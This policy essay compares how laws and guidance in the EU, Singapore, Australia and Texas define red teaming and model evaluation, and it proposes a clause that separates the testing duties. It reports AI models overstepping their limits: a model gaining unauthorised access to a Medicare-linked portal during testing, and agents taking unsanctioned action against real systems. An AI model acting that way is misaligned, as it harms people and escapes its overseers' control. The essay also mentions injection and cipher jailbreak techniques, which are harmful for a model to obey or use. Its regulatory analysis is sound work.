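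Workshop participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods. CSET notes in a footnote that some red teamers and researchers disagree, arguing that the term now also covers safety testing, which doesn't always involve imitating an adversary. The word "often" in the American definition allows for this broader use. A legislator could avoid the dispute by replacing the term with a description of the activity, such as "people who act as adversaries and try to make the model fail".

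CSET's most useful proposal is that testers checking a model's safeguards should perhaps always attack an unguarded version too and compare the results. Suppose a chatbot completes 3 of 50 hacking tasks with its safeguards on. If the unguarded version completes 4, the model mostly lacks the skill. If it completes 40, the safeguards are preventing nearly all the harm, and one good jailbreak could undo them. An official who saw only the first result could not tell these two cases apart.

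This comparison would have closed the gap in Biden's order. It would add less in the EU, where signatories of the Code must already compare a model's risks with and without mitigations. It also doesn't work for every safeguard. A developer that left biology papers out of the training data, for example, can't simply switch that measure off.

CSET also suggests measuring how much a prompt has to change to get past the safeguards on different versions of a model. Edit distance, a count of the changes that turn one piece of text into another, would be easy to calculate but a poor measure of an attacker's effort. For example, putting a request into Morse code changes almost every character, but a free converter can do it in about a second.

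### Singapore names its tests

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has gone much further in naming tests and attacks. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on language models, such as a shop's customer service chatbot. It covers five risks:

- made-up or inaccurate answers
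- bias in decisions
- undesirable content
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts

The kit has separate tests for two kinds of adversarial prompts, direct injections, which a user types in, and indirect ones, which reach the application through other material. The white text in the Munich company's CVs is an indirect injection. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention such attacks, so a developer might test only what users type and not documents. A developer following the kit would have to test both.

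The kit would also have settled the argument over the Denver staffing company's 400 pairs of CVs. Changing one attribute of an applicant and checking whether the decision changes is a "perturbation test", which IMDA lists under bias, so nobody would need to decide whether it was red teaming. IMDA also treats benchmarking and red teaming as separate methods.

Naming a test doesn't determine how much of it a company must do. In AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, a guide to the software that runs the kit's tests, the user picks a test for data leaks, chooses the number of prompts, clicks "Run" and gets a grade from A to E. Suppose a company chose ten prompts at random from a large set and the application leaked nothing. The highest leak rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time is

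1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So the company could get a perfect score for an application that leaks data in response to a quarter of such prompts. IMDA advises on how much testing an application needs, but its guide is voluntary, so a company can still choose to test only ten prompts.

IMDA also does not set a single pass mark for all applications, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation sets its own thresholds before testing.

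### International standards

IMDA aligned its kit with ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard cited in Colorado's 2024 act. A company can follow that standard and still choose its own test methods. ISO and IEC have started a project on red teaming within ISO/IEC 42119, their series on testing AI.

A detailed red-teaming standard could provide the kind of protocol that Article 55 seems to require, as long as it left testers free to choose their attacks. But following the standard would not create a presumption of compliance unless it became a harmonised European standard.

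Participants at CSET's workshop acknowledged that there were no best practices yet for red teaming or adversarial testing. CSET would like a body such as NIST to collect and publish some. That would help most if NIST also chose one meaning for "red teaming", because it currently uses the term in several senses, and a law that borrowed its usage would be just as ambiguous.

### Precise guidance and vague law

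Singapore's kit is precise but not binding. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found a similar pattern elsewhere. They examined rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and other territories, plus the EU, as of July 30, 2026. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and definitions clustered in guidance and strategy documents.

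Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues reviewed legally required model developers to evaluate their models. They left out the United States and China and did not report how many texts name particular attacks, so their results are only indirect evidence of how unusual Singapore's kit is. But a binding law with the same level of detail would clearly be rare.

Their method includes a useful test for legislators. It counted a provision as a rule on evaluation only if the provision specified who must measure or check something and what they must measure or check. A duty to hold an annual audit would fail if it didn't specify what the auditor should examine.

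Article 55 would pass, because providers must evaluate their models for systemic risks. The Texas defence would fail, because it gives companies a reason to test but doesn't require anyone to do so. The interim reporting duty in Biden's order would also fail, because it didn't require any testing. However, a provision can pass and still allow very weak testing.

### Australia's proposed evaluation duty

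Australia may soon have a binding duty, as the EU does. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and OpenAI reported this in September. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and a regulator to enforce them, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

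*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six standards. Companies would have to maintain security controls, deal with major risks, report cybersecurity incidents, permit independent assessment of their models, publish safety frameworks and respond to changes in the rules.

The Australian government says companies must "allow independent evaluation of their models" (quoted in Stark, 2026, *Australian government set to hold big AI responsible*). Stark observes that the government has explained little about how some of its plans would work. "Allow" is a weak verb, because a company could comply by giving an outside laboratory access to its model, even if the laboratory ran only a few maths questions or never tested anything.

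White's summary, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, changes the government's verb. It says companies must "introduce independent model evaluations", which would oblige them to arrange the evaluations, whereas the government's wording might only require companies to allow them.

The government can still fix this, because it has not yet introduced the legislation. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* gives early 2027 as the expected date. Neely (2026) reports in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* that a September consultation paper proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. To pass Schwab and colleagues' test, the bill would need to name who evaluates the models and what they measure. White reports that the regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute,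 which would be an obvious candidate to evaluate the models.

### The case for open terms

A good reason to keep detailed methods out of a statute is that testing changes faster than law. Several of the benchmarks that IMDA recommended in January 2026 were still in development, and it advised readers to check whether better ones had come out since. An agency can update such a guide fairly easily, but a legislature might take years to replace an obsolete test. A law written in 2023 around machine-generated strings such as GCG's would not have required anyone to test for hidden instructions in a CV.

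Naming a test also gives developers a reason to train for it, and a stronger one if a fine depends on the score. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) warns that relying too much on public rankings can lead to models that do well on the test at the expense of ordinary use.

Some vagueness also accurately reflects the state of the practice. CSET thinks people should expect some ambiguity while it is still developing, partly because terms borrowed from cybersecurity don't fit AI perfectly. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar trade-off within each exercise. Detailed instructions can steer testers towards problems the organisers already had in mind, but with too little guidance testers may find nothing relevant to how people will use the model.

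A duty that states its purpose can still be understood when its terms are poorly chosen. For example, the stated aim of Article 55 is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which is a good reason not to read the French term "essais contradictoires" too literally.

These arguments are convincing against listing benchmarks in a statute, but much weaker against defining the duties themselves. A legislature can require a company to search for failures without choosing the attacks, and leave an agency to recommend current methods. Open terms also depend on somebody checking how companies interpret them. The AI Office can do that while a model is on the market, but in Texas a court might not look at a company's test until the company is defending a lawsuit.

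### A clause with separate duties

Article 55 puts evaluation, adversarial testing and the purpose of mitigating risks into one clause. As an illustration, a legislator could split it up like this:

> A provider has four duties for each systemic risk it has identified. First, it must measure how far the model could contribute to the risk, with its safeguards and, where possible, without them, under a protocol written before the test. Second, it must have people act as adversaries who search for ways to make the model and its safeguards fail and are free to choose and adapt their attacks. Third, it must reduce the risk to a level it set before testing, or keep the model off the market. Fourth, after the last change that could affect the risk, it must repeat the measurement and attack the version it will release, including with kinds of attack that it did not use to train the model or to choose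 between versions. Work under one duty does not fulfil another. For each test, the provider must record the version, the testers, their time and access, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the results and any changes that followed.

The draft doesn't use "red teaming", "evaluation" or "adversarial training", so a company can't comply by relabelling its work. Schwartz and colleagues support separating the search for failures from measurement, using red teaming to identify failures and field testing, which studies people's regular use of a system, to find out how extensive those failures are.

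Turin's file would no longer be enough, because the company reran only the attacks it had trained on. Ghent would already have done most of the required work, but if it then trained its model on the ciphers and the three new jailbreaks, it would need different attacks for the final test.

A determined company could still comply fairly cheaply:

| Duty | Cheapest way to comply | What would make that harder |
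|---|---|---|
| Measure | An easy test that doesn't bring out the model's full ability | Standards for elicitation, as in the Code |
| Search | Two inexperienced testers for a day | Guidance on qualifications and time |
| Fix | A very generous level of acceptable risk | Limits set by a regulator |
| Retest | Holding back one weak kind of attack | Outside testers who choose the attacks |

The right-hand column mostly belongs in guidance, where officials can revise it.

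### What it would cost and miss

Cost estimates are rough, partly because none of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied came with complete figures. If ten testers spend 20 business days on one risk and five new testers spend 10 days on the final version, the total is 250 days of work. At an assumed $1,500 a day, that costs $375,000, excluding computing and the staff who fix the problems. A company that can train a model large enough to fall under Article 55 could probably afford this, but it may have more difficulty finding testers who know both biology and jailbreaks.

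Delay could cost a company more than hiring the testers. The two rounds of testing would take six weeks if nothing went wrong. If the second team found a serious failure, the company would have to fix it and test again with new attacks. The draft doesn't require a model that nobody can jailbreak, since no company could meet that standard. But a company that set a strict level of acceptable risk might need several rounds, which gives it a reason to choose a looser level.

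The draft also applies only to risks that the provider has identified, so it would do little about a danger nobody had thought of. It would not show how often ordinary users have problems, and Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing for that purpose. CSET points out that testing a language model alone can miss failures that arise when an application connects it to other services, such as a search engine. The AI Office would need separate rules for those applications.

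The draft could increase the risk that AI models act against real systems or people during testing, because more companies would have to test models without their safeguards. According to Stark, the model that got into the Australian government website was being tested at the time. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. A legislature that adopted the draft would therefore also need a rule on secure test environments. Australia's proposal would cover this better than Article 55 does, because the proposal's security controls would apply at every stage of development.
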